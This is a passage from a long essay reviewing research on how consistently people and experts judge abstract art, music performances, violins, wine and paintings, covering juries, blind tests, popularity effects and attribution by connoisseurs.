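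For a master's thesis, *The Idiosyncrasy of Preferences Across Domains*, Deng (2022) had 100 people recruited online rate 42 abstract artworks and 42 money gambles, all twice in one session. A gamble might offer a 25 per cent chance of winning $3 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $4, so anyone can work out its average value. People's two ratings correlated at 0.80 for the gambles but 0.63 for the art. Since the same people rated both, carelessness can't easily explain the difference, and some of the inconsistency must come from judging art in particular.

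Agreement differed far more. A typical person's ratings correlated with the group's average at 0.82 for gambles and 0.37 for art. In a separate group that rated faces, the correlation was 0.67.

### Natural things and made things

Abstract art may be an extreme case, because it has no recognisable subject to give people similar associations. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) therefore compared faces, natural landscapes, the outsides and insides of buildings, and artworks. People agreed much more about faces and landscapes than about buildings or art.

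Isik and Vessel (2019), in *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, quote correlations between each person's ratings and the average of everyone else's: 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.38 to 0.40 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. These are higher than correlations between pairs of people because an average is less noisy than one person's ratings. Squaring them gives a rough estimate of the correlation between pairs, about 0.7 for faces and 0.1 for artworks.

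In a second experiment, the same people judged both landscapes and building exteriors. They agreed with each other more about the landscapes, but each person's judgments were equally reliable for both. Vessel and colleagues found similar retest reliability across all their domains, so noise alone can't explain the low agreement on art and architecture.

In *Beautiful nature* (2018), the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics describes another task, in which people could keep a picture on the screen for longer by pressing keys rapidly. They again agreed most about faces, then landscapes, and very little about architecture or art, so the pattern doesn't seem to be a quirk of rating scales.

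Vessel and colleagues suggest that faces and landscapes matter to everyone's behaviour in similar ways, so people learn or inherit similar responses to them. Most people have no such common use for a painting, so they draw on their own experience when judging one. This is a plausible guess, but the experiments measured how much people agree, not why.

### Who has typical taste?

Some people's preferences are closer to the average than others', and researchers can study twins to investigate why. In *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024) reanalysed 1,547 Australian twins' ratings of abstract images, scenes and faces. They measured each person's "taste-typicality" by correlating that person's ratings with the average ratings of everyone else except their twin.

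Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in taste-typicality than fraternal twins, genes are a likely reason. In this comparison, genetic differences accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in taste-typicality for scenes and 33 per cent for faces. For abstract images they accounted for none; 29 per cent of the variation came from surroundings that twins share, such as a childhood home, and the rest from individual experience and measurement error.

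This suggests that people learn to like the abstract images that others like, though only one of the study's two samples rated abstract images. The result doesn't mean that genes determine which landscape someone prefers. Two people can have equally typical taste and still favour different pictures, and identical twins agreed on particular images only slightly more than fraternal twins did (average correlations of 0.64 and 0.60, against 0.54 for unrelated people).

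Having typical taste in abstract images was also almost unrelated to having typical taste in faces, so someone whose taste in faces is close to the public's may have unusual taste in abstract art.

The study probably understates occasion noise, because Bignardi and colleagues excluded anyone whose repeated ratings correlated below 0.5. They also excluded people who gave every image the same rating. The two rules removed about 16 per cent of the complete twin pairs for abstract images but only 3 per cent for scenes, which suggests that more people rate abstract images inconsistently than the remaining sample shows.

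### Do experts agree more?

The philosopher David Hume thought a true judge of art needs delicate perception, practice and freedom from prejudice. If training helps people perceive merits that are really there, experts should agree with each other more than novices do.

Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020), in *Warm, lively, rough?*, compared how much 50 art history students and 50 psychology students agreed about abstract art. Each student rated three works, by Kandinsky, Miró and Fritz Winter, on 14 scales, then rated them again at least two days later. The art history students knew far more about art, but they didn't consistently agree more than the psychology students did.

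For liking, private taste made up 81 per cent of stable taste among the art historians and 91 per cent among the psychologists. Hume would predict a difference in this direction, but the figures rest on only three artworks, and a second group of 50 laypeople scored 85 per cent, closer to the art historians' figure than to the psychologists'. Specker and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact figures.

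Both groups agreed much better on some descriptions. Across all 100 students, only 34 per cent of stable variation was private when they rated how warm or cold an artwork appeared, and 41 per cent for how happy or sad. So people can largely agree on what a painting is like without agreeing on whether they like it. (Who painted it is a different matter again, since that question has a right answer.)

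Experts judge art differently from novices. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* reports that the two groups differed in their ratings of beauty and liking, but gave similar ratings of how pleasant and arousing the emotions in an artwork were. Bimler, Snellock and Paramei (2019) found that non-experts exaggerated the difference between abstract and representational paintings, while experts appraised the two kinds similarly. But experts can differ from novices on average without agreeing with one another.

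There is even less evidence on whether experts are more stable in their preferences. Reymond, Pelowski and colleagues (2020), in *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images*, showed 16 paintings to 75 students of art history or design and 72 psychology students, first for a tenth of a second each and then for as long as they wanted. The correlation between liking at the two viewings was 0.69 to 0.73 for the art students and 0.83 to 0.84 for the psychology students.

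This wasn't a true retest, so it isn't good evidence that expertise makes people less consistent. The art students spent longer on each picture (a median of 62 seconds, against 45), and may have changed their minds because they looked more carefully. The correlations also appear to compare each person's average liking across the pictures. If so, they measure whether people who gave high ratings overall did so again, and someone could reverse their entire ranking of the paintings without affecting the result.

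Reymond and colleagues also cite a contrasting result from *More than the Sum of its Parts* (Commare, Rosenberg and Leder, 2018). When art historians and non-experts rated the complexity of paintings on two occasions, the art historians were far more consistent. The two results could both be right, because this study measured judgments of complexity, not liking. Training may well make people more consistent in how they describe a picture but not in how much they enjoy it.

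Few studies retest art experts, and those that do mostly use students. Judges at the California State Fair were given the same wine three times without being told, but curators, critics and dealers have not faced a comparable test. We therefore know a good deal about how consistently laypeople judge art and professionals judge wine, but very little about how consistently professionals judge art.

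### Familiarity and labels

People may share some tastes in art because they have seen the same pictures. In *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and mere exposure*, the psychologist James Cutting (2003) found that people tended to prefer the Impressionist paintings that books reproduced more often. When he briefly showed students the less familiar ones during a lecture course, that preference disappeared. If people come to like pictures by seeing them often, a canon can partly sustain itself, because publishers keep popular pictures familiar by reprinting them.

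Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), the philosopher Aaron Meskin and colleagues repeatedly showed students paintings by Thomas Kinkade, a commercially successful painter whom critics tend to despise. The students came to like them less. Perhaps repeated viewing gives people time to notice a picture's faults as well as its merits. But these paintings were all by one painter, and the researchers themselves judged them bad, so the experiment is better evidence that exposure doesn't always increase liking than that there is an objective standard of quality.

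These effects build up over repeated viewings, but a single repeat seems to matter little. In the twin study, repetition explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in ratings. Isik and Vessel found no overall change when people rated short films of dance and landscapes a second time on the same day. Exposure therefore probably explains little of the noise in a typical retest, but over years it could shape what a whole population likes.

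Information about a work can change people's judgments much faster. Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, reviews experiments in which people rated the same works higher when they believed a professional artist had made them, and higher still when they believed the artist was famous. They liked a work less if they thought a computer had helped create it. Learning that an object was a duplicate lowered its value for paintings but not for cars.

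People also valued works more when they believed the artist had spent longer on them. That effect reversed if they had first read a text stressing talent over effort, so the same fact can count for or against a painting, depending on what the viewer has just been thinking about.

Expertise protects against some of these influences but not others. Reymond and colleagues cite a study in which sponsorship swayed laypeople's preferences for paintings more than experts'. But according to Chamberlain, being told who or what had made a work affected artists at least as much as other people. In one experiment, telling people that a work hung in the Museum of Modern Art in New York rather than in a local gallery changed only expert artists' preferences. Novices may not have known enough about museums for the name to impress them. Experts who know where a painting hangs could therefore agree with each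 other more than novices do, even if they see nothing in it that novices miss.

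## How reliable are music juries?

Few art professionals have faced a hidden retest, in which they unknowingly judge the same work twice, but researchers have given one to musicians several times. Music suits this test because a recording sounds the same each time, and thirty seconds of one student's trumpet playing is hard to recognise. Like wine judges, music jurors are trained people doing a job, and their verdicts can make a career.

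### The Chopin Competition

In *The reliability of evaluation musical performance by music experts*, Manturzewska analysed the marks, on a scale from 0 to 25, that 28 jurors each gave to 77 pianists for playing a Chopin polonaise at the 1960 International Chopin Piano Competition in Warsaw. She was studying what makes pianists successful and wanted to use the marks as her measure of success, so she needed to know whether she could trust them.

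At first sight, the jurors' marks seem unreliable. One juror gave the 77 pianists an average of 10, and another an average of 21. A mark of 15 put a pianist 8th in one juror's ranking, 24th in a second juror's and 65th in a third's. Individual marks ranged from 4 to 25 among the quarter of pianists with the best averages, and from 0 to 22 among the quarter with the worst.

But a range exaggerates disagreement, because each of these groups received more than 500 marks and a single eccentric one can stretch it. The best quarter averaged 19.0 and the worst 8.0, with standard deviations of 3.1 and 3.5. If the marks roughly follow bell curves, a random mark for one of the best pianists would beat a random mark for one of the worst about 99 times in 100. The jurors had no trouble telling these two groups apart. They had much more trouble with the pianists in between. The jurors' favourite got marks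 from 18 to 25, while a pianist who came 34th got anything from 8 to 22. (The top of the scale accounts for some of that difference, since nobody could give the favourite more than 25.)

The marks of two jurors correlated at 0.596 on average, well above the 0.34 that Ashton found for wine judges. By the formula for consensus, this means that shared taste makes up about 60 per cent of the variation in marks, once we leave out differences in generosity. Manturzewska concludes that common criteria explain only about a third of the variation, and that individual ratings are therefore unreliable even when they come from the best experts. The third seems to come from squaring the correlation, which measures how well one juror's marks predict another's. Squaring understates what the jurors share, because both sets of marks also contain private taste and noise, so the jury looks considerably better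 than Manturzewska's conclusion suggests.

The other 40 per cent mixes private taste with occasion noise, and the competition marks can't separate the two because no juror marked the same performance twice. Some of it may have been stable. When Manturzewska grouped the jurors whose marks were most alike, the Scandinavians tended to end up together, as did the Germans and Austrians, and lapses of attention wouldn't produce that pattern. But the two largest groups mixed nationalities, and she suspects that personality and different schools of piano playing also mattered. Politics may also have mattered in Warsaw in 1960, so some of the stable differences could reflect a preference for one side's pianists rather than a taste in music.

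### Hearing the same performance twice

Manturzewska also ran a retest using recordings of five of the pianists playing Chopin's Polonaise-Fantaisie. She repeated two of the recordings to make a series of seven. Ten selected experts listened individually, while 60 professional pianists who taught at Polish academies and 30 people without musical expertise listened in groups.

In *Chopin 2025* (2025), a Polish Press Agency interview, the psychologist Julia Kalenska-Rodzaj says the experts didn't notice the repeats and gave the same recording different marks depending on what they had just heard. Since the playing was identical, this is strong evidence that context affects marks. But each listener heard only two repeats, so the result is a weak basis for estimating the size of the effect.

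*Time to Decide* (Waddell, 2018) describes a 1977 experiment by Harold Fiske in which 33 recent graduates in music education rated 40 trumpet performances, 20 of which were repeats that the judges didn't know about. They scored rhythm, phrasing, technique, interpretation and the overall performance on five-point scales. Retest reliability ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, so some of these judges were more consistent than the average wine judge and others were much less consistent.

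Fiske tried to find out what the consistent judges had in common. Brass players were more consistent than the rest, which makes sense because they were judging trumpet performances. Better performers were no more consistent than weaker ones. Graduates with better grades in music theory and history were less consistent, though with only 33 judges, that correlation may be a fluke. Fiske later tested whether differences between the two halves of the brain might explain it, with little success.

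Training made a much clearer difference in a study by Kinney (2009), *Internal Consistency of Performance Evaluations as a Function of Music Expertise*. Students heard 45 short piano excerpts, 15 of which were exact repeats, and rated each from 1 to 7 for accuracy and for musical expression. Their mean retest correlations were:

| Listeners | Accuracy | Expression |
|---|---|---|
| No musical training beyond general school lessons | 0.10 | 0.18 |
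| At least two years in a school band, orchestra or choir | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Music majors | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The untrained students' second ratings were almost unrelated to their first. A group of graduate students and music faculty was even more consistent than the music majors. Familiar tunes raised consistency a little, but much less than training did.

Ratings of accuracy were not the steadier ones in this experiment, even though accuracy sounds closer to a matter of fact. This may be because the performers played on software that supplied the correct pitches, so there were no wrong notes to catch and "accuracy" was a vaguer idea than it would be in an exam. The result therefore doesn't contradict Hodgson's finding that wine judges were more consistent about wines they rejected.

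Kinney offers another explanation for the effect of training. People who have studied music for years may take such a task more seriously or find it easier to concentrate through 45 excerpts. If so, the experiment partly measured patience, and some of the noise in ratings collected from the public would come from the circumstances rather than the listeners' ears.

Expertise has also failed to help in several other studies. In an earlier experiment by Fiske, a panel of brass specialists gave trumpet players much the same ratings as a panel of other musicians did. In Latimer's study of auditions for a festival choir, described in *Choral Performance Assessment*, experienced adjudicators were no more reliable than music teachers or people from outside music education, and none of the three groups was reliable enough. Perhaps training improves consistency up to a point, after which more training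 adds little.

### Which qualities do judges rate most steadily?

Most judging forms ask for separate marks for qualities such as tone, rhythm and interpretation. Latimer's review finds that judges agree fairly well on the overall mark but poorly on the separate ones. The separate marks also tend to follow the overall mark closely, so researchers suspect that judges decide on a final mark from a general impression and then fill in the rest of the form to fit. If so, the separate marks provide much less information than their number suggests.

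Even the most technical qualities can be contentious. Michael and Gilman (2021), in *The Myth of Intonation as an Objective Measure of Singing Quality*, note that expert judges of singing often agree little about voice quality. Their title indicates that they don't consider singing in tune an objective measure either, even though pitch corresponds to a frequency that instruments can measure.

Parncutt (2018), in *The reliability/validity of cognitive/emotional approaches to the evaluation of musical performance*, argues instead that adding up a form's marks for separate qualities makes a verdict more reliable but less valid, because a fixed list of qualities cannot credit a performance that is excellent in a way nobody foresaw. The two positions are compatible, since each separate mark may be less reliable than an overall mark while their total is more reliable than any of them. Latimer also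 reports that some carefully constructed scales have improved on the traditional forms.

Parncutt would still let jurors trust their overall reaction, because he thinks the purpose of a performance is to move an audience. A competition that followed his advice would accept some inconsistency to avoid rewarding the wrong thing.

### Experts and the public

If a single juror is unreliable, the obvious remedy is to average the marks of several. In *Music Performance Assessment*, Passarotto, Altenmüller and Müllensiefen (2023) set out to measure how many jurors a reliable average needs. They drew on the book *Noise* and on generalizability theory, a branch of statistics that divides the variation in marks among its sources, much as Hönekopp's method does for ratings of beauty.

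Generalizability theory provides two measures of how dependable the jurors' average marks are. The generalizability coefficient measures how reliably the averages rank the performances. A strict juror does not lower it if that juror marks everyone. The dependability coefficient measures how reliable the marks themselves are, so it also counts differences in strictness as error. The generalizability coefficient is the relevant one for the Chopin Competition, where all the jurors heard the same pianists. The dependability coefficient matters when different panels mark different candidates, because a candidate's mark then depends partly on how strict the panel is.

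The average ratings from experts and ordinary listeners had a correlation of 0.786. It took more ordinary listeners than experts to reach about the same reliability. This fits well with Kinney's results, since a single rating from an untrained listener is less reliable, but averaging more ratings can make up for that. The correlation understates how similar the two groups' tastes are, because both averages contain some noise. If each average had a reliability of 0.9, for instance, the correlation without noise would be about 0.87. Experts and the public would still differ somewhat about which performances were best.

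The musicians' ratings of their own performances were almost unrelated to anyone else's, perhaps because musicians are poor judges of their own playing. But if each musician rates only one performance, the ratings will also differ because some musicians are more modest than others, and there is no way to correct for this as there is with a juror who marks everybody.

### Does it matter who plays first?

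Averaging works when jurors' errors are independent, but some aren't. At the Queen Elisabeth Competition in Brussels, all the jurors hear the finalists in the same order. In 1996, Renato Flôres and Victor Ginsburgh examined whether that order affected the results for 120 violinists and 132 pianists in 21 competitions. According to Parncutt's summary of the study, musicians who played near the start were less likely to win, and those who played on the last day had a better chance.

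The organisers draw the order by lot, so later players could only have been better to begin with by chance. Parncutt lists several possible explanations. Jurors may remember recent performances more vividly. They may begin with high hopes and become more realistic. Or they may come to like a piece as they get to know it, which is plausible here because all the finalists must play a new concerto written for the competition. The study's main weakness is that it has only 21 winners, one from each competition, so the evidence that order matters is stronger than the evidence for why it matters or exactly how much.

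Adding jurors to the hall won't remove errors caused by the order of performances, because all the jurors hear the same order. If they all like the new concerto more by Thursday, they will all give Thursday's pianists slightly higher marks, and the error will look like agreement, as it can when a wine panel tastes from a single bottle. Parncutt suggests having additional jurors listen to recordings at home, each in a different random order, so that the effects of order cancel out.

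Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours found in *Expert Opinion and Compensation* (2003) that pianists who placed higher at the Queen Elisabeth went on to greater success, in recordings and in the opinion of critics. The running order affects the ranking but has nothing to do with talent, so the economists could use it to isolate the part of a pianist's ranking that was due to luck. They found that this part also helped careers. A good ranking therefore brings success whether or not the pianist deserved it, which makes later success poor evidence that the jury chose well. Their estimate rests on the same modest number of finalists, and it assumes that the running order affects careers only through the ranking.

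### Watching instead of listening

Chia-Jung Tsay's *Sight over Sound in the Judgment of Music Performance* (2013) is probably the most famous study of music competitions. Tsay gave people six-second clips of the top three finalists in international competitions and asked them to pick the winner. People who heard the sound, with or without video, did no better than chance (33 per cent). People who watched silent video picked the winner roughly half the time. The results were similar for people with and without musical training.

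The clips don't establish that juries choose winners by how they look. The three best pianists at a major competition all play superbly, and six seconds of sound may be too little to separate them, whereas jurors hear whole recitals. We also don't know what people picked up on in the silent clips. The cues could be anything from showmanship to movements that go naturally with good playing.

Later experiments support this caution. Samuel Mehr, Daniel Scannell and Ellen Winner (2018) reproduced Tsay's result with her own clips but not reliably with other performances, and they concluded that it reveals little about how people judge music in general. Jonathan Wilbiks and Sung Min Yi (2022) failed to replicate Tsay's follow-up study of ensembles.

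We get better evidence from experiments that keep the sound fixed and change only the picture. Parncutt describes several. Klaus-Ernst Behne and Clemens Wöllner combined one piano soundtrack with footage of different pianists, and the ratings changed considerably. Charles Elliott did something similar with flautists and trumpeters, and judges rated Black performers and women lower on average for identical sound. These effects were weak or absent in some judges. Another study found no consistent bias towards attractive performers among highly expert raters.

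In Waddell's own experiment, a pianist recorded a Chopin étude, then a version in which he loses his place and stops for several seconds. In one video he looks frustrated after the mistake and in another he doesn't. 105 people, about half of them musicians, each rated one of five videos as it played. The mistake alone lowered the musicians' ratings only briefly. It lowered the final score only when the pianist looked upset about it. Looking upset without a mistake had no effect. Because the experiment used one pianist and one piece, the size of the effect may differ in other performances.

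Jurors who all see a performer grimace may well judge the performance alike, just as wine judges may agree when they all see the same label. But a listener who had only the sound could never fully predict the jurors' verdicts, however good their ear. How well someone can predict a verdict therefore depends partly on whether they can see everything the judges saw.

Listeners' judgments also depend on what they are told about a recording. In a 1972 experiment that Waddell describes, Robert Duerksen played 439 students the same recording of a Beethoven sonata twice. He told them that one performance was by a professional and the other by a student auditioning for a graduate course. They rated the "professional" higher on every quality, including the accuracy of the rhythm and the pitch, and music majors were misled as readily as everybody else. Another 78 students, told only that they would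 hear two recordings, preferred the second, although Duerksen had only pretended to change the tape.

### Old violins

For centuries musicians have agreed that the violins Antonio Stradivari and Giuseppe Guarneri made in Italy are the best in the world. Claudia Fritz and colleagues tested whether players still prefer them when they don't know which violin they are playing.

In *Player preferences among new and old violins* (2012), 21 experienced violinists wore dark goggles in a dimly lit hotel room and tried three new violins and three old Italian ones. Thirteen chose a new violin as the one they would most like to take home. The least popular of the six was a Stradivari. When the researchers asked 17 of the players whether their favourite was old or new, seven said they didn't know, seven were wrong and three were right.

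Critics objected that a hotel room is a poor place to judge a concert instrument, and that three old violins can't represent all the rest. The second study, published in 2014, addressed much of the first objection by having ten well-known soloists try six old and six new violins in a rehearsal room and then in a concert hall. Each soloist chose one to replace their own on an imaginary tour. Six chose a new violin, and the soloists did no better than chance at telling old from new. In 2017 the researchers reported that audiences in Paris and New York thought the new violins projected better and liked them more, but also couldn't tell which were new. All three studies used only a few instruments, so they can't establish that new violins are generally better. But they make it hard to argue that old violins are superior in a way any expert can hear.

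So players agree about old violins partly because they know the same reputations, and this kind of agreement is stable and easily learned. They still agree somewhat when they don't know which violin is which, as one new violin was the clear favourite among the soloists. But private taste seems to be strong. Charalampos Saitis and colleagues (2012) had skilled violinists rank a set of violins repeatedly, and found that individual players ranked them consistently but differed widely from one another. This is closer to how people judge abstract art than to how they judge wine.

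### Why some songs become hits

In the experiments so far, people judged, or at least marked, on their own. Outside a jury room, we usually know what other people like. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts studied the effects of this knowledge in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), often called the Music Lab experiment.

Researchers set up a website where about 14,000 people, many of them teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so they could compare how popular the same songs became in each.

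Different songs won in different worlds, which would not have happened if taste alone determined success. When people could see the download counts, popular songs became more popular, and it became harder to predict which songs those would be. Both effects grew when the site listed songs in order of downloads. "Lockdown" by 52metro came 26th among people who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another.

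Quality still had some effect on a song's success, if we measure quality by how the song did among the independent listeners. The best songs rarely did very badly, and the worst rarely did very well. For songs in the middle, almost any result was possible. Middling pianists fared similarly with the Chopin jurors, though for a different reason.

Coco Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the experiment's data in 2012 and separated the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it afterwards. Seeing the counts mainly affected what people chose to listen to. Once they had heard a song, its popularity made little difference to whether they downloaded it. On this reading, visitors' tastes were fairly steady, and the worlds diverged because people in different worlds heard different songs. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that people have no firm taste in music. Real hits also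 have marketing budgets and famous singers behind them, so the commercial market may be more or less predictable than the experimental one.

Public vote counts are therefore different evidence from independent verdicts. Early votes affect what later visitors look at, so a large lead may reflect far fewer independent judgements than there are votes. Wang and colleagues used public votes of this kind, from StackExchange, for training.

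### Between wine and abstract art?

The figures from music seem to put it somewhere between the other two, at least for retest reliability:

| Verdicts | Retest reliability | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Wine judges (Ashton's averages) | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Music majors rating piano excerpts (Kinney) | 0.62 to 0.64 | |
| Chopin Competition jurors (Manturzewska) | | 0.60 |
| Students rating abstract paintings (Leder and colleagues) | 0.71 | about 0.2 |

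The Chopin jurors agreed with each other more than wine judges or art viewers did. We can't fill the gaps in the table with figures from neighbouring rows. The jurors' consensus and the music majors' retest reliability, for example, come from different people, who judged different performances on different scales. Dividing the first figure by the second would suggest that about 95 per cent of stable taste in piano playing is shared, which is hard to believe given that jurors from the same country tended to mark alike.

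The range of quality matters even more, as it did in comparing wine judges with doctors. The first stage of the Chopin Competition included pianists whom the jury thought poor as well as future prizewinners. If the same jurors marked only the finalists, and the standard deviation of the finalists' true quality were half as large, shared variance would fall to a quarter, from 0.60 to 0.15. If private taste and noise stayed at 0.40, consensus would be 0.15 / 0.55, or about 0.27. The jurors would appear to agree less than wine judges do, even though they were as discerning as before.

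The length of the music also affects how consistently people rate it. Joel Wapnick and colleagues found in 2005 that listeners rated 60-second excerpts more consistently than 20-second ones. Kinney's excerpts lasted about 34 seconds, while the Chopin jurors heard complete pieces.

The judges were also answering different questions. The Chopin jurors had to say how well someone played, while half of the women in Leder's study said how much they liked a painting. People can admire a performance without enjoying it, but Waddell surveyed concert audiences of 300 and 433 and found that the two tend to go together. The difference in wording may therefore not explain much of the gap in consensus. Deng avoided most of these problems when comparing art with money gambles by having the same people rate both in one session. A fair ranking of wine, music and painting would need a similar design, with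 hidden repeats of all three and a comparable spread of quality in each.

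## What do connoisseurs learn that can be checked?

In most of the tests so far, people rated how good something was or how much they liked it. Connoisseurs also name grapes, detect faults and work out who painted a picture, and we can check whether these judgments are right as well as whether they are consistent. If training gives connoisseurs a real skill, it should be easiest to see in these tasks.

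### What can wine experts identify?

Wine experts can tell red wine from white with their eyes shut, though many people believe they can't. *Resolving the apparent paradox of multisensory expertise* (Bortolotti, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which experts sorted reds from whites by smell alone, but failed with rosés. Novices did just as well, so the experiment is better evidence that the wines smell different than that experts have a special skill.

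Experts do better than novices on finer distinctions, according to several studies described in *How we learn to like*, a review of how people learn to perceive food and drink. Wine experts were better than novices at identifying everyday smells and the smells of wine faults, and students training as sommeliers named smells better than other students did. When researchers added a lemon scent to the scent of cloves, experts noticed the lemon at lower concentrations than other people did.

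There is less evidence that experts can detect fainter smells in general, and they were better at naming only some household smells. This suggests they have learned particular smells rather than having better noses. Selection may also explain some of the difference, since people who can't tell smells apart are presumably less likely to become sommeliers.

Experts' descriptions of a wine also seem to carry more information than beginners' descriptions. Bortolotti and colleagues discuss an experiment by Qian Janice Wang and Charles Spence, in which 168 people described a white wine, a rosé, and the same white dyed to look like the rosé. Beginners described the smells of the undyed white and the rosé fairly similarly (a similarity of 0.64), while the descriptions from the two more experienced groups differed more (0.43 and 0.48). But the experienced tasters described the dyed white almost as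 if it were the rosé (0.89, compared with 0.59 for beginners).

Bortolotti and colleagues argue that both results arise because experience teaches people which smells go with which colours. This knowledge helps with ordinary bottles and misleads only when somebody adds dye. The evidence for this explanation is thin. Everyone could see the wines, so some of the experts' success may have come from seeing the colour, and experts and beginners did not clearly differ in how far the dye misled them.

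Recognising a grape variety is harder than telling two wines apart. In *Evidence for Discriminant Specific Tastes in Chardonnay Wines Among Other White Wines*, 14 panellists tried to pick out the Chardonnays from a set of white wines, and nine did better than chance. The panel was right 66.7 per cent of the time by smell and 58.6 per cent by taste. This is a real ability, but much less than someone would need to name the vineyard and the year.

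Experts seem to do worse still with blends. *Wine psychology*, a review of the field, describes a test in which 15 people drank seven sparkling wines from opaque glasses and estimated the share of white grapes in each. The review cites this as something wine writing implies experts can do, but that they can't do blind. Only four of the 15 were experts, so the test proves little by itself, but *Multisensory Flavour Perception* reports the same failure across studies of wine and whisky blends.

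*Rats can distinguish (and generalize) among two white wine varieties* (Frasnelli, Chivers and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence that a grape can have a recognisable smell, even though wines vary with soil, weather and winemaking. Rats sniffed four Rieslings and four Sauvignon Blancs from several countries. Half of the rats got a sugar pellet for pressing a lever after a Riesling, and the other half for pressing it after a Sauvignon Blanc. Nine of the eleven rats learned the task, taking about 750 to 1,600 sniffs.

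When the researchers then tested the rats on wines they had never smelled, the rats were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for familiar wines. The rats had partly memorised the bottles, but they had also learned something about the grapes, without any wine vocabulary. People who study wine could easily misjudge their own progress by mistaking memory of some wines for knowledge of a grape, and only unfamiliar bottles can distinguish the two.

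### Artists, children and chimpanzees

Psychologists have run a similar test on abstract art, which people often say a child could have painted. Hawley-Dolan and Winner (2011), in *Seeing the Mind Behind the Art*, showed students pairs of paintings, one by a well-known abstract expressionist and the other by a child, ape, monkey or elephant. The students were asked which painting they liked more and which was the better work of art. The second question may have no true answer, but the students' choices can be checked against the record of who made each painting.

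Yong (2011), in *A child couldn't paint that*, reports that 32 art students and 40 psychology students saw 30 pairs of paintings, which the researchers had matched for features such as colour and brushstroke. The first ten pairs had no labels. Half of the rest had correct labels and half had the labels swapped, so that a Rothko might be labelled as the work of a monkey.

In *Could Your Child Really Paint That?* (Winner, 2018), people chose the artist's painting as the better work 65 per cent of the time without labels, 79 per cent with correct labels and 62 per cent with swapped ones. So the labels had some influence, but people mostly responded to what they saw. Yong reports that the labels swayed only the psychology students.

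The art students chose the artist's work in 67 per cent of the unlabelled pairs. Simkin (2011), in *Abstract art grandmasters score like class D amateurs*, argues that this margin is embarrassingly small by comparing it with chess ratings, which convert the difference between two players into a chance of winning. A lead of 200 points gives about a 77 per cent chance, so an artist whose work is chosen over an ape's only 67 per cent of the time would be rated less than 200 points above the ape. If the ape is rated as a novice, the great abstract artists rank as weak amateurs at best on this scale.

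The joke comparing paintings to chess players has a serious flaw, because viewers decide which painting wins. The 67 per cent therefore depends on how inconsistent the students were as well as on how much the paintings differed. The researchers also chose the children's and animals' paintings for their resemblance to the artists' work, which is like matching a chess player against only the strongest novices.

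A majority vote can also turn a small margin into a large one. If each student had an independent 65 per cent chance of choosing the artist's work in every pair, a majority of 25 students would choose it about 94 per cent of the time. In practice, nearly everyone may mistake a particular child's painting for the artist's, and adding voters won't help with that pair.

Several follow-up studies tested what people were responding to. In *Your kid could not have done that*, people had to say which paintings were by artists. They were right 63 per cent of the time, by Winner's account, and did about as well when they saw the paintings one at a time. Other participants, who didn't know who had made the paintings, rated the artists' work higher for intention and visual structure but didn't find it more inspiring.

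Alvarez, Winner and colleagues (2015), in *What Gaze Fixation and Pupil Dilation Can Tell Us About Perceived Differences*, repeated the original questions with 12 of the pairs. Students chose the artist's work more often than chance when asked which was better, but not when asked which they liked. The result on liking is uncertain, because the study recorded answers from only 25 students and the original study had found a preference for the artists on both questions. Still, it suggests that people can recognise skill in a picture they don't enjoy.

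People may not even be recognising artistic skill. Straffon, Perea‐García and colleagues (2025), in *Traces of Intentionality*, replaced the famous artists with untrained adults, who had two minutes for each painting. People could still tell these paintings from chimpanzees' work 69 per cent of the time, and found them more balanced and organised. Evidently, even untrained adults leave signs of planning that chimpanzees don't. So the 2011 experiment is good evidence that people perceive abstract paintings in similar ways, but weaker evidence that they perceive what makes a Rothko better than other adults' work. Art students did not do much better than psychology students, so little of this ability seems to come from training.

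### Who painted it?

Art connoisseurs face a much harder version of the question when they decide which of several skilled painters made a picture. In the nineteenth century, the Italian critic Giovanni Morelli, who had studied medicine and taught anatomy, tried to make such attributions more systematic. He advised looking closely at minor details such as ears and fingernails.

He reasoned that painters think hard about a face or a composition, and their pupils and imitators copy it just as carefully. But painters draw an earlobe out of habit, and an imitator may not notice how they do it. A connoisseur can therefore learn a painter's habits from securely documented works, then look for them in a disputed one.

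Morelli's most celebrated success was a sleeping Venus in Dresden. The gallery's catalogue listed it as a copy after Titian, but Morelli argued that it was an original by Giorgione. In 1525 a Venetian collector had recorded a sleeping Venus by Giorgione with a Cupid beside her, and noted that Titian had finished the Cupid and the landscape. The Dresden picture had no visible Cupid, but X-rays later revealed a damaged one that a restorer had painted over.

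The X-rays are strong evidence that this is the picture the collector saw. They can't show who painted the Venus, though, and some scholars now credit Titian with a larger part of it. Morelli also knew about the written record, so this wasn't a blind test of his eye.

A better example of consistent accuracy may be an unidentified collector of Venetian drawings. The collector wrote an artist's name on each sheet, and so many of the names seem to be correct that scholars call the collector the "Reliable Venetian Hand". But scholars often have to check those names by studying the style themselves, so part of this success is agreement between connoisseurs.

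Connoisseurs have also agreed on a wrong attribution. In 1937 Abraham Bredius, a leading authority on Dutch painting, hailed a newly discovered *Supper at Emmaus* as a masterpiece by Vermeer. Han van Meegeren had painted it shortly before. He confessed in 1945, and chemists found a modern synthetic resin in the paint. A method that relies on a painter's habits works less well when a forger has studied those habits or when experts badly want a discovery to be real.

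### When does expertise develop?

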